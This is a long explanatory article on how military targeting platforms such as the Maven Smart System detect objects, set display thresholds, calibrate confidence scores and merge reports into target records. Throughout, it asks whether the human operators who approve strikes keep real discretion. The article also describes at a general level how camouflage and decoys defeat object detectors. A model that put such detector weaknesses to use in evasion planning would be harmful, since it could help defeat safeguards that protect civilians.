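# How military targeting software presents options to human operators

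## Targeting, the people who do it, and the software they use

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, decide how to attack it, and check the result. Staffs used to do this with paper maps, printed photographs and computer terminals that did not share data. Many now use a single software platform that gathers satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces, marks possible targets on a map, and suggests which aircraft or gun could hit them. Officials and vendors stress that a person still approves each strike, but that person works from a screen that engineers laid out and a list that an algorithm sorted, and often has little time. How much choice the person has depends on the software and on the headquarters that uses it.

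### The targeting cycle

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review from the University of Southern Denmark (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), describes targeting as the use of weapons or other capabilities against people or objects to produce effects that serve an objective.

When a commander wants to cut the supplies that reach an enemy's front line, staff officers turn that aim into guidance on which kinds of target matter most and what limits apply. In the next step, target development, specialists study the supply network, pick out the depots, bridges and fuel stores it depends on, and build a file on each one. The file records the target's exact coordinates, its function, its link to the commander's aim and the civilian buildings nearby. When a file is good enough, the specialists nominate the target, which means they formally propose that the commander approve it for attack.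 The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves or rejects the nomination, often at a meeting that works through many of them. Planners then choose a weapon and a unit to deliver it, the unit strikes, and analysts compare images from before and after to judge the damage. If a depot still works, it goes back on the target list.

Real staffs do not follow these steps strictly in order. Weapon selection in particular overlaps with approval, because the likely damage to a neighbouring apartment block depends on which bomb the planners intend to use.

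Deliberate targeting is planned in advance. A depot does not move, so the staff can spend days or weeks on its file. Dynamic targeting deals with what the plan missed, such as a mobile missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel or a known target that turns up somewhere new. The staff then has hours, or only minutes, before the launcher leaves, and a handful of people must run through checks that several offices would share for a planned target. Faster software is most useful in dynamic targeting, where there is also the least time for checks. In deliberate targeting, even a careful file can go out of date, and officers may then strike a building whose use changed after the analysts last looked at it.

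Titles differ between armed forces, and one person may hold two jobs, but the division of labour is broadly the same everywhere. An intelligence analyst examines images, intercepted communications and reports, and judges what an object is. A targeteer is a military specialist who develops, checks and nominates targets. A legal adviser tells the commander whether a proposed attack would comply with the law of war. The approving commander decides whether to attack and is responsible for that decision. "Operator" is the general word for any of these people when they are working on a target in the software.

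Some standing limits apply to everyone involved in targeting. The no-strike list contains protected sites, such as hospitals and schools, which forces may not attack unless the sites lose that protection. Rules of engagement are orders from higher authority that set when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons, and they can be stricter than the law. A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the harm that a given weapon, aimed at a given point, would do to civilians and civilian property. If the estimate is high, a more senior commander usually makes the decision.

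### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the law of war. Its report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* contains the ICRC's own observations, followed by a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The report describes decision-support systems as computerised tools that produce analyses, recommendations and predictions to inform human decisions.

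Such tools are much older than modern AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It follows rules that people wrote and always gives the same answer for the same input, so an officer can check it by hand. With machine learning, engineers train a model on labelled examples, and the model classifies a new object as a missile based on how closely it matches the objects labelled "missile" in the training data. Nobody wrote the rule for that classification, and an officer cannot reproduce it by hand.

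The newer systems are also involved in more of the decision. The ICRC distinguishes descriptive output, such as identifying a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, from prescriptive output, which recommends an action. Its example of prescriptive output is a message that identifies the vehicle as an enemy tank with 85% confidence, describes it as a threat, and recommends long-range artillery as the best course of action.

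Even then, no gun fires until somebody orders it to. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects targets and applies force without human intervention once somebody has activated it, in the definition that Nadibaidze and colleagues use. Palantir, the American company behind the US military's main targeting platform, says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report that Newsmax ran as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

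The distinction matters, but it only establishes who acts last and is a poor guide to how much thinking that person does. Nadibaidze and colleagues are similarly wary of the word "support" because it implies that the system strengthens the human role, when in many cases the system appears to diminish it. They also argue that years of international debate about autonomous weapons have drawn attention away from other military uses of AI that may have more influence on how force is used.

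### Four conditions of discretion

Holland Michel worries most about systems that merge many steps into one. Previously, one person might identify the vehicle, another judge the threat and a third choose the weapon. A single output can now contain all three judgements, and the last human in the chain can only accept or reject them together. The ICRC calls this the "rubber stamp" trap. To avoid it, the organisation wants users to be able to understand an output, challenge it and check it against another source, with time to deliberate and the practical ability to disregard it.

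Discretion, in what follows, means the choice that an operator can really exercise, which may be much less than the choice that a procedure grants on paper. It rests on four conditions, close to the ICRC's list:

- the operator can see the evidence behind a proposal;
- the operator has time to check it;
- the operator has alternatives to it;
- the operator can refuse it without penalty.

For the tank with the 85% score, seeing the evidence means seeing the image itself, with its age and source, not just a coloured symbol and a number. Having time means being able to open the image, compare it with something else and question the analyst before the next proposal arrives. Alternatives are easy to overstate, because a menu of three artillery batteries offers only a choice of how to strike and leaves out waiting, watching the vehicle for another hour or leaving it alone.

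The ability to refuse is the hardest condition to observe from outside. An officer may have every right to say no, but a refusal may require a written explanation while an approval requires a click, or superiors may judge the headquarters by the number of targets it strikes in a day. The ICRC asks that users keep the capacity to disregard an output, but how hard it is for them to use that capacity also matters.

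All four conditions have to hold at once. For example, an operator needs more than a symbol to examine and enough time to examine it, since a full evidence file is of little use to someone with ten seconds. Each condition is also a matter of degree, and the same software can meet it in one headquarters but not in another because staffing and orders vary.

A commander with complete discretion can still make bad decisions. The ICRC itself accepts that well-designed systems may help commanders meet their duty to consider all the available information, and some advocates expect fewer civilian deaths as a result. Discretion matters because approval is supposed to be a safeguard against the system's mistakes. An officer who cannot detect a mistake, or cannot act on it, does not provide that safeguard, even if the system is usually accurate.

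### Maven Smart System

The platform the public knows most about is the Maven Smart System (MSS), the US military's main AI-enabled system for targeting and command. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 to label objects in drone footage.

Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. The project's founders wanted to solve this problem, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS also cites the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, has said that staff once spent 97% of their time collecting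 data and 3% analysing it.

Google was an early partner in Maven but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over soon afterwards and has remained the main contractor. CSIS uses "Maven" for the whole Pentagon program, including the computer-vision models that recognise objects, and "MSS" (Maven Smart System) for the software platform that displays those models' output alongside many other data feeds. Press reports often call both "Maven".

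In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, says that much of Cukor's fight was to get past the separation between intelligence staffs, who study the enemy, and operations staffs, who direct the fighting. The resulting system, MSS, puts intelligence material on a platform that operations staff use directly. Its users can pick a detected object on a map, compare the aircraft or guns that could strike it, order the strike and watch the result without changing systems. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

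Stanley described this as a revolution, and it plainly is one in the labour it saves, but the gain for discretion is less certain. Each handover between systems took time, but it also put the target in front of another person who might notice that something was wrong. Without the handovers, the approving officer may be the only person left who could catch a problem.

MSS has spread quickly. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that it is used by all US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular function. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran. Not all of these users choose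 targets. The Pentagon is extending the platform to logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgets, and many of the new users may never see a target nomination.

NATO has its own version of the Maven Smart System. The alliance finalised a contract with Palantir on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs its military operations. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system reached this milestone on 22 June 2026 and that a separate NATO board cleared it for the alliance's classified network. A system can meet its technical requirements and receive security clearance even if many of the staff who should use it do not. In November 2026 Colonel Arnel David, the officer in charge of the rollout, told Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* that the generals were convinced but many of his peers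 preferred to stick with PowerPoint.

The formal status of MSS in the United States changed during 2026, and the outcome is still unclear. In a memo of 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, an approved acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. He wrote that this would give it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). He also gave future contracting to the Army and ended a 2022 arrangement under which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the MSS licences and ran the text functions. The Chief Digital and AI Office now had sole oversight. The Pentagon had already awarded Palantir a contract worth up to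 $480 million in 2024 and raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025, according to Newsmax.

On 13 November 2026 the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered a change of vocabulary across the government. *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists MSS among the programs the office supports and says existing programs will continue without interruption. It is unclear whether MSS had become a program of record by then. In late November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still mentioned a directive to give it that status but did not report that the Pentagon had done so.

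MSS is not representative of some other targeting systems. According to press accounts, Israel's Gospel proposes buildings and other structures for attack, and its Lavender system rates individual people as suspected militants. Ukraine's Delta is closer to MSS in design. It is a shared digital map where units combine reports from their drones, sensors and observers. The person approving a strike faces different questions with a list of names than with a map of vehicles, so a finding about Lavender may not apply to MSS.

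### What the public evidence consists of

Governments classify these systems, and outsiders cannot observe them in use during a war. Public information about them comes largely from vendor documents, official demonstrations, journalism and military exercises. Nadibaidze and colleagues say that it is often hard to establish which technologies a system contains and, without privileged access, to identify its precise role in a particular use of force. They treat their findings as signs of a trend rather than a definitive description.

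Each kind of source has its own slant. Vendor documents and demonstrations show the intended workflow with clean data and a favorable scenario. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an AI assistant about the battlefield and receives proposed courses of action. The demonstration showed capabilities that the company still planned to build. Journalists have interviewed people whom the Pentagon would rather keep quiet, but many of them speak anonymously, and some helped build what they describe.

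The most quoted figure comes from exercises, where a wrong approval kills nobody. An assessment of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024, which CSIS cites, found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using MSS could match the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that drew on more than 2,000 staff.

The public figures also mostly measure speed, volume and headcount. CSIS writes that MSS can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour or quality of judgement, but its figures cover targets struck, time saved and staff replaced. It doesn't give the rate of wrong identifications or the number of proposals that operators turned down, which would be the figures most relevant to discretion.

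Even basic facts can become unavailable to the public. The renamed Pentagon office's website now lists only two leadership positions, fewer than earlier versions did. In November 2026, Vincent found that spokespersons would not confirm who was running the MSS program.

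## How software detects objects and decides which ones to show

Many targets that reach an operator through a platform such as MSS begin as detections, which are objects that software has found and labelled in sensor data. A computer model and a cut-off score, both set up in advance, largely determine which objects appear on the screen. Even an operator with good evidence, enough time and full freedom to refuse can assess only those objects.

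### From an image to a box on the screen

A computer-vision model can search a satellite image of a desert for mobile missile launchers that an enemy may be hiding there. Training one such model might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book about Project Maven.

Many models work in two steps. They first propose regions, which are patches of the image likely to contain an object, and then give each region a label from a fixed list, such as "launcher", "tank" or "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) describes the usual output as a label, a score and a bounding box, the rectangle that marks where the object is. The model often draws several boxes around the same vehicle, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and discards those that overlap it. Other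 models propose and label regions in a single step and produce the same kind of output.

The list of candidates is long at this stage, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that many scores cluster near zero. The platform therefore shows a person only the detections that score above a set value, called the display threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would draw a box around a shape on an open road that scores 0.91 as a launcher, but not around a shape half under a tree that scores 0.38. CSIS reports that the box is yellow in MSS, but does not give the threshold or say whether an analyst can change it.

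The software can miss a real launcher at either stage. If the model proposes no region around the launcher, no later step can recover it, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of how detectors cope with unfamiliar conditions. The model may also propose the region but score it too low. In both cases, the operator's screen shows no launcher.

### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance

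A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives a score of 0.8 to many detections, about 80% of them are correct. Training alone doesn't guarantee this. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) recounts Guo and colleagues' conclusion that deep neural networks, the type of model most detectors use, are systematically overconfident.

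Temperature scaling is a simple remedy. Engineers use labelled images that the model did not train on to find a single number to divide the model's raw outputs by, so that its confidence scores match how often it is right. The model's labels don't change, so a truck wrongly labelled a launcher with a score of 0.95 would still be labelled a launcher, but perhaps with a less misleading score of 0.7.

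The correction holds only for images like the ones engineers used to work it out, including in how common the object is. Suppose half the objects in the engineers' test images were launchers, and nine out of ten detections with a score of 0.9 were correct. A launcher was then nine times as likely as any other object to receive that score. Now suppose an analyst runs the same model over a region where the objects look the same but only one in 100 is a launcher. For every 9 launchers that score 0.9, 99 other objects will get the same score, so the chance that such a detection is a launcher is 9 in 108, or about 8%.

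Objects can also look different in new conditions. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a model may then give high scores to wrong detections and low scores to correct ones, and the size of the error can differ between types of object. A tank and a launcher that both score 0.9 may therefore deserve different amounts of trust. Recalibrating the scores doesn't restore lost accuracy. In an experiment on street scenes described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), recalibration improved the scores, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

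Even a perfectly calibrated score measures only how likely the label is to be correct. In the ICRC's example of a message that reports an enemy tank with 85% confidence, a vision model's score could support identifying the object as a tank, but it wouldn't show whose tank it is or whether it still works.

Pierson (2026) writes in *Sensing the Threat* that there is limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty in operations. She was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produced Maven's computer-vision models, and she strongly favours wider use of the technology.

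### False alerts and misses

Suppose the software scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. It finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. The operator then sees 90 true alerts and 198 false ones (2% of 9,900), so 31% of the 288 alerts are correct.

Even with these error rates, two alerts in three are wrong because launchers are rare. The model's recall, the share of launchers it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are right, is 31%. A vendor could also truthfully say that the model classifies 98% of objects correctly, since it rightly ignores 9,702 objects that are not launchers. In a region with only 10 launchers among the 10,000 objects, the same model would produce 9 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so its precision would fall to 4%.

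Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates.

| Display threshold | Launchers shown | Launchers missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter (finds 70%, flags 0.3% of the rest) | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70% |
| Original (finds 90%, flags 2%) | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
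| Looser (finds 97%, flags 8%) | 97 | 3 | 792 | 11% |

The threshold also affects the operator's workload. At a minute per alert, one person needs an hour and 40 minutes to review the alerts at the strict setting, nearly five hours at the original and almost 15 at the loose one. A headquarters that is short of analysts therefore has a reason to prefer the strict setting. Its screen will look more reliable as a result, but nothing on it will indicate that 30 launchers are missing.

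The right setting depends on the consequences of each kind of error and on what else is in the area. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), Manson describes an argument she has heard from people planning for a war in the western Pacific. They argue that once civilian ships have had time to leave a declared area of sea, an algorithm that can detect that something is there may be good enough, even if it cannot tell which ship it is. This reasoning relies on base rates, and it is sound if the civilians have left. But a fishing boat with a broken radio might miss the warning and stay, and the algorithm could not tell it apart from a military ship.

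Reviewing alerts can correct only one of the two kinds of error. An operator who opens the image behind each of the 288 alerts can, with enough time and skill, reject all 198 false ones. But this review cannot find any of the ten missed launchers, because a missed launcher produces no alert and so never becomes an option for the operator to accept, refuse or compare with something else. A bus that the model fails to detect beside a launcher also produces no alert, and missing it could lead to civilian deaths.

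To find misses, somebody has to look at what the software left out. In the example, 9,712 objects got no box and ten of them are launchers, so an analyst who checked unflagged objects at random would go through about 970 for each launcher found. Another sensor, or an analyst who scans the original image manually, may also find a missed launcher. Pierson wants machine detection to be the default and manual scanning to be an exception that staff must justify, because she thinks nobody can keep up with the volume of imagery by hand. Fewer people would then be able to notice a miss.

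### Published accuracy figures

Few public figures exist on Maven's accuracy, and most are old. In December 2017 the project sent its first algorithm to the Middle East to label video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. A week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One.

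Manson's book gives a worse account of the software's early use in Somalia. Special operators there found it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). The two accounts may not conflict, since "accuracy" can refer to several measures. The model in the launcher example scores 90%, 31% or 98%, depending on the measure.

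The best-known comparison between people and software comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to two summaries of that report, soldiers made correct identifications 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. An article on the news platform Nordot says that the task was to identify a tank and that Maven's figure fell to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* refers to objects in general and adds that the training data emphasised deserts. The 84% and 60% figures don't include false alerts, so an officer cannot use them to work out how many of the boxes on a screen would be right.

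These numbers are old, and CSIS writes that by all accounts MSS has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. That may well be true of its detectors, but there appears to be no comparable public measurement from 2025 or 2026 to confirm it. On its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA claims "high accuracy" for its models.

In 2024 the agency also launched a pilot program to set a government standard for how robust and reliable computer-vision models should be, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has since accredited two models, one of them from its own Maven program. Accreditation means that a model met the agency's criteria, but outsiders can't learn from it how often or where the model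 is wrong.

### Terrain, camouflage, decoys and training data

A model's accuracy depends heavily on where it is used. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Accuracy fell because the models had learned what a person looks like against a particular background.

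The algorithms had similar problems in Ukraine in 2022. They were not adapted to snow or to tanks, Manson says in the podcast, and they also had trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to the review. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the models overnight on images of the long Russian column outside Kyiv, and performance improved. This is good evidence that a determined staff can repair a detector during a war, but it also means that operators were using models whose error rates nobody had had long to measure.

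Changed conditions are a particular problem because they tend to make detectors miss objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a detector that Oksuz and colleagues trained on one set of street images and tested on another. They had chosen its thresholds using images that resembled the training set. On the new images, most of its errors were missed objects. The study covers only road traffic, but if military detectors behave the same way, a model used in unfamiliar conditions will show the operator fewer objects, and the operator could easily conclude that fewer are there.

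Camouflage is a deliberate attempt to defeat detection. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained detectors on 360 pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They then tested the detectors on 303 real pictures of vehicles under branches, netting or multi-spectral covers, which are designed to hide a vehicle from more than one kind of sensor. Performance dropped substantially. The vehicles were mostly still easy to see in these close-up photographs taken from the ground, but the camouflage hid the details that distinguish one tank or self-propelled gun from another.

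The team then used image-generating models to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. They measured the effect in mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the real objects with fewer wrong labels. The score rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, but by only 4.4 for multi-spectral covers, and that gain required extra training on real examples. The method is therefore a partial remedy, at least for camouflage that developers know about and can imitate. Satellite images contain far less detail than these photographs, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work from orbit.

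Confusing similar vehicles can matter more in targeting than elsewhere. Pierson notes that an intelligence report may need only the word "tank", whereas the difference between a T-72 and a T-90, two Soviet-designed tanks, can have operational and legal consequences for a strike. Models need fine-grained labels to make such distinctions, and these labels go out of date as an enemy modifies its equipment. She argues that American approval procedures make this worse because they freeze a model at the version officials approved.

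Decoys cause false detections. An inflatable launcher is designed to score highly, and it may outscore a real launcher under a camouflage net, which lowers the real one's score. Raising the threshold is therefore a poor defence against decoys. An operator usually needs other evidence, such as heat or radio signals, to tell a decoy from a real launcher.

Many of these failures go back to the training images. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, list several ways in which a collection of images can mislead a model:

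- Some groups or conditions appear too often or too rarely, as deserts and snow did in Maven's case. This is sampling bias.
- Rare types of object get lower recognition rates, which is awkward when the rare type is a missile launcher or an ambulance.
- The people who label the images bring their own assumptions, often without noticing.

They add that suitable data is scarce for many military situations. Maven began as an effort to label data for the campaign against Islamic State, so its early data reflected that war.

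The list of labels also causes errors. Most detectors have no label for "unknown", as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* explains, so they may assign an unfamiliar object to the nearest familiar category. If the training images included no water tankers, a detector could label a long vehicle with a cylinder on its back as a launcher. Pierson recommends collecting negative examples, which are images of things that resemble a target but are not one. She says these often matter as much as the positive ones.

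### Human analysts also miss things

Supporters of automated detection reply that human analysts also make mistakes. According to Bloomberg's figures, soldiers were wrong 16% of the time. Manson says that before Maven, five people could watch a drone feed all day and still miss a lot, and CSIS noted that nobody watched some of the footage. According to Kraus, an algorithm used during one early American raid detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Models don't tire as people do, although they can repeat the same mistake on every image.

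Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who blamed delays to the project for the deaths of ten civilians in an American drone strike in Kabul that did not involve Maven. No one can test that claim. A detector might have marked people the crew had overlooked, but it could not have determined whether the driver of the targeted car was a militant.

The reply is strongest for footage that nobody would otherwise watch. A model that finds 60% of the tanks in such footage gives operators options they would not have had, and its misses leave them no worse off. NGA's director has said that analysts sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. The reply is weaker where analysts used to search the whole image and now look only at the boxes. The software's misses then replace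 human ones, and whether this is an improvement depends on miss rates that the armed forces have not published.

Options that the software adds can also lead to harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that in Syria in 2019, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the strike that followed killed two men. According to a survivor, they were farm workers on their way home.

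## How separate reports are merged into one target record

A detection shows only that something in an image looks like a launcher or a command vehicle. Before nominating it as a target, staff usually want other evidence, such as an intercepted radio call, an informant's report or a radar track that ends at the same place. Data fusion combines these reports into one estimate of what the object is and where it is. The software keeps the result in a target record, a file that holds everything linked to one target. Everyone who later works on the target starts from that record, so any mistake made in merging the reports is passed on to all of them.

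### Why armed forces merge their data

The Maven Smart System at US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by Manson that CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly, and GZERO Media (2026) gives Manson's more recent figure as "more than 179". Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports more than 150 kinds of sensor. The two counts could both be right, because two radars of the same model are two sources but one kind of sensor.

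CSIS writes that the older systems could not easily share data, partly because drone video, ground radar and intercepted signals often came in custom formats. Cukor, who led the effort to replace those systems, estimated from memory that staff using them spent 97% of their time gathering data, but he offered no time study to support the figure. At that rate, an analyst would have 18 minutes for analysis in a ten-hour shift, compared with five hours if fusion cut the gathering to half the shift.

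Manson told Hendrix that Cukor's frustration began during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where he struggled to get regular information about the roadside bombs that were killing Americans. He and a young Marine once took a computer server to Kandahar by helicopter, but they ended up using it mainly for heat.

Fusion can give operators more evidence and more time to check it, both of which they need to exercise discretion. An analyst who can open a radio intercept beside a drone image can notice when the two conflict. But headquarters decides whether analysts spend the saved hours on checking, and it may prefer that they produce more targets.

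### From raw feeds to one estimate

Suppose a staff suspects that a two-storey building on the edge of a town is an enemy command post. A drone has filmed it, a listening station has located a military radio nearby, and an informant has mentioned it in a typed report.

The software first has to convert the separate reports into a common format. *Observation basics*, part of Palantir's developer documentation for its defence products, describes how one of those products stores data about things in time and space. The smallest unit is an observation, such as one GPS signal from a cargo ship, along with the ship's name and flag. Administrators must define the expected shape of the data in advance, and the software does not index an observation that fits no defined shape. A report in an unexpected format could therefore be missing from search results before anyone has judged its value.

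This documentation shows what Palantir's products can store. According to CSIS, Palantir says its platform powers MSS, but the Pentagon's configuration is not public, and its screens may show more or less than the documentation describes.

Next, the software aligns the reports in time and place, because their sources use different clocks and coordinate systems. A clock error of 30 seconds misplaces a truck travelling at 60 km/h by 500 metres. The informant's report is harder to align because it carries the date on which somebody typed it, and the informant may have seen the building three days earlier.

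The software or an analyst must then decide which reports concern the same object, a step that engineers call association. A common test compares the distance between two reported positions with each sensor's typical error. If the drone's position is typically off by 20 metres and the radio fix by 100 metres, two reports of the same object would typically differ by about 102 metres (the square root of 20² + 100²). A gap of 130 metres is therefore unremarkable, and the radio may well be in the building. It may also be in a neighbouring one, so a well-designed system also checks for other evidence, such as a cable or an antenna on the roof.

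Once the software has accepted the match, it estimates a single position. The standard method weights each report by one over the square of its error, which gives the drone's report 25 times the weight of the radio fix. The fused position lies 5 metres from the drone's, with an error of 19.6 metres. The radio fix barely improves the location estimate, but it may help a great deal in identifying the target, because a building with a busy military radio is more likely to be a command post than a silent one.

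Finally, the software or a person attaches the result to the target record. In Palantir's *Create Target*, a record can hold one target type, one military symbol code, and a location that a user enters by hand or takes from a track (a series of observations of one object). It can also hold the reasoning behind a detection, including the name of the algorithm, the model and the time. These details would tell an operator a good deal about where the target came from, but they are optional.

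### What the data model allows

All of this happens inside a data model, which defines the kinds of object, property and relation that can exist in the software. Palantir calls its data model an ontology. Palantir's *The Ontology system* describes it as turning disparate sources into coherent objects, properties and links. Developers of a mapping tool can then request all the vehicles in an area without knowing how each service stores its tank data.

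The defence version that Palantir publishes has entries for targets, units, facilities, ammunition types, intelligence reports, "collateral concerns" and many other things, along with rules for how they connect. Palantir's *Target* defines a target as a task, a single combined attempt to impose an effect, and requires each target to link to exactly one "targetable entity". Palantir's *Targetable Entity* defines that entity as a physical asset "with military significance".

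The staff is still trying to establish whether the building on the edge of town has military significance. Someone has to create a targetable entity before the target can exist, and from then on the software treats the building as militarily significant. This isn't necessarily harmful, since the staff has to keep its file somewhere and can regard the entry as provisional. But a colleague who opens it a week later may not know that it was provisional.

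The model can represent the families on the upper floor as a collateral concern, but only if somebody enters one. Paper forms also had boxes, but an analyst could write in the margin. The closest equivalent in *Create Target* is an optional free-text description. An analyst can type any doubt there, but software can sort, filter and raise alerts far more easily on a fixed field than on a sentence.

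### One report counted twice

The simplest way to combine reports on a target's identity is with the odds form of Bayes' rule, which updates a probability as each report arrives. Suppose that before any reports arrive, a building has a 10% chance of being a command post, or odds of 1 to 9. A report then arrives that is nine times more likely if the building is a command post than if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by nine gives 1 to 1, or 50%. A second report of the same strength multiplies them by nine again, giving 9 to 1, or 90%.

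The second multiplication is correct only if the reports are independent, meaning that, whatever the building really is, an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. If the second report just repeats the first, it would have appeared whatever the building was, so it multiplies the odds by one and the probability stays at 50%.

| Reports in the record | Probability if all are independent | Probability if all repeat the first |
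|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 50% |

A screen that lists four confirmations looks the same in both cases. Many real cases fall between the two. If a second analyst takes a fresh look at the same image, her agreement might triple the odds that it shows a command post, raising the probability from 50% to 75%.

Copying is only one way for reports to lose their independence. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, also lists streams that share a source of noise, a map or a prior assumption. In targeting, two analysts who have never met may both call the building a command post because they consulted the same old database. An informant may say yes because an officer who had seen the satellite image asked him a leading question. The record would then hold one item of imagery and one from a human source that appear to confirm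 each other independently.

Data can circulate back to the system that first sent it and be counted twice. Funk, Dagan and colleagues call this rumour propagation or double counting in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (2023). *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) calls it "data incest" and labels as "WRONG!" the formula that multiplies dependent beliefs as if they were independent.

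*State Estimation* (2026) works through a case in which two systems keep exchanging the same original estimate. Each system processes the other's message as new information, so their calculated uncertainty falls towards zero even though no information has been added. Similarly, if a position has an error of 100 metres, fusing two copies as if they were independent reduces the stated error to 71 metres, and fusing 100 copies reduces it to 10 metres, but the position is no more accurate.

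If the software has a record of what two estimates have in common, it can remove the shared part. In the command-post example, two files contain the same factor of nine, so the correct combined factor is 9 × 9 ÷ 9 = 9. Keeping track of what is shared usually takes heavy computation, according to *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020). A method called covariance intersection does not need this record. It combines estimates cautiously enough to be safe under any overlap, so two copies of an estimate with an error of 100 metres still give an error of 100 metres. But it also gives 100 metres for two independent estimates, whose combined error should be 71 metres. Funk and colleagues reduce this excess caution when engineers know part of the pattern of overlap.

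These methods suit sensors that report a position and a numerical error. They are much harder to apply to an informant's remark that one agency has summarised and another has quoted. In that case, somebody has to trace each report back to the original observation, so an operator needs to see where each report came from.

Published product documents describe fields that record some of a report's origins. Palantir's *Create Target Intel Target* requires users to name the discipline, such as imagery or signals, of each piece of intelligence they attach to a target. The source field is optional. Palantir's *Link tracks* includes the source system in a track's identifier, and its *Intelligence* allows a link to whoever produced a report. None of these fields records which earlier reports a new one draws on, so an operator could learn that two agencies agree without learning that one had read the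 other's report. An armed force could add such a field but would have to keep it filled in. Among 179 sources there are 15,931 possible pairs, and any pair may have something in common.

Manson says the military would have to disclose how many information sources it uses to corroborate each target before anyone could judge how well it vets them. That figure would be welcome, but it would need to count original observations rather than entries in a record.

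### Two objects merged into one

The radio 130 metres from the building could belong to a real command post three doors away, and the building could be a clinic. If the software matches the two, the radio report and the drone's picture of the clinic are both accurate, but the merged record wrongly places the command post's radio traffic at the clinic's coordinates. More interceptions will strengthen the case against the clinic, because the software has already linked the radio to it.

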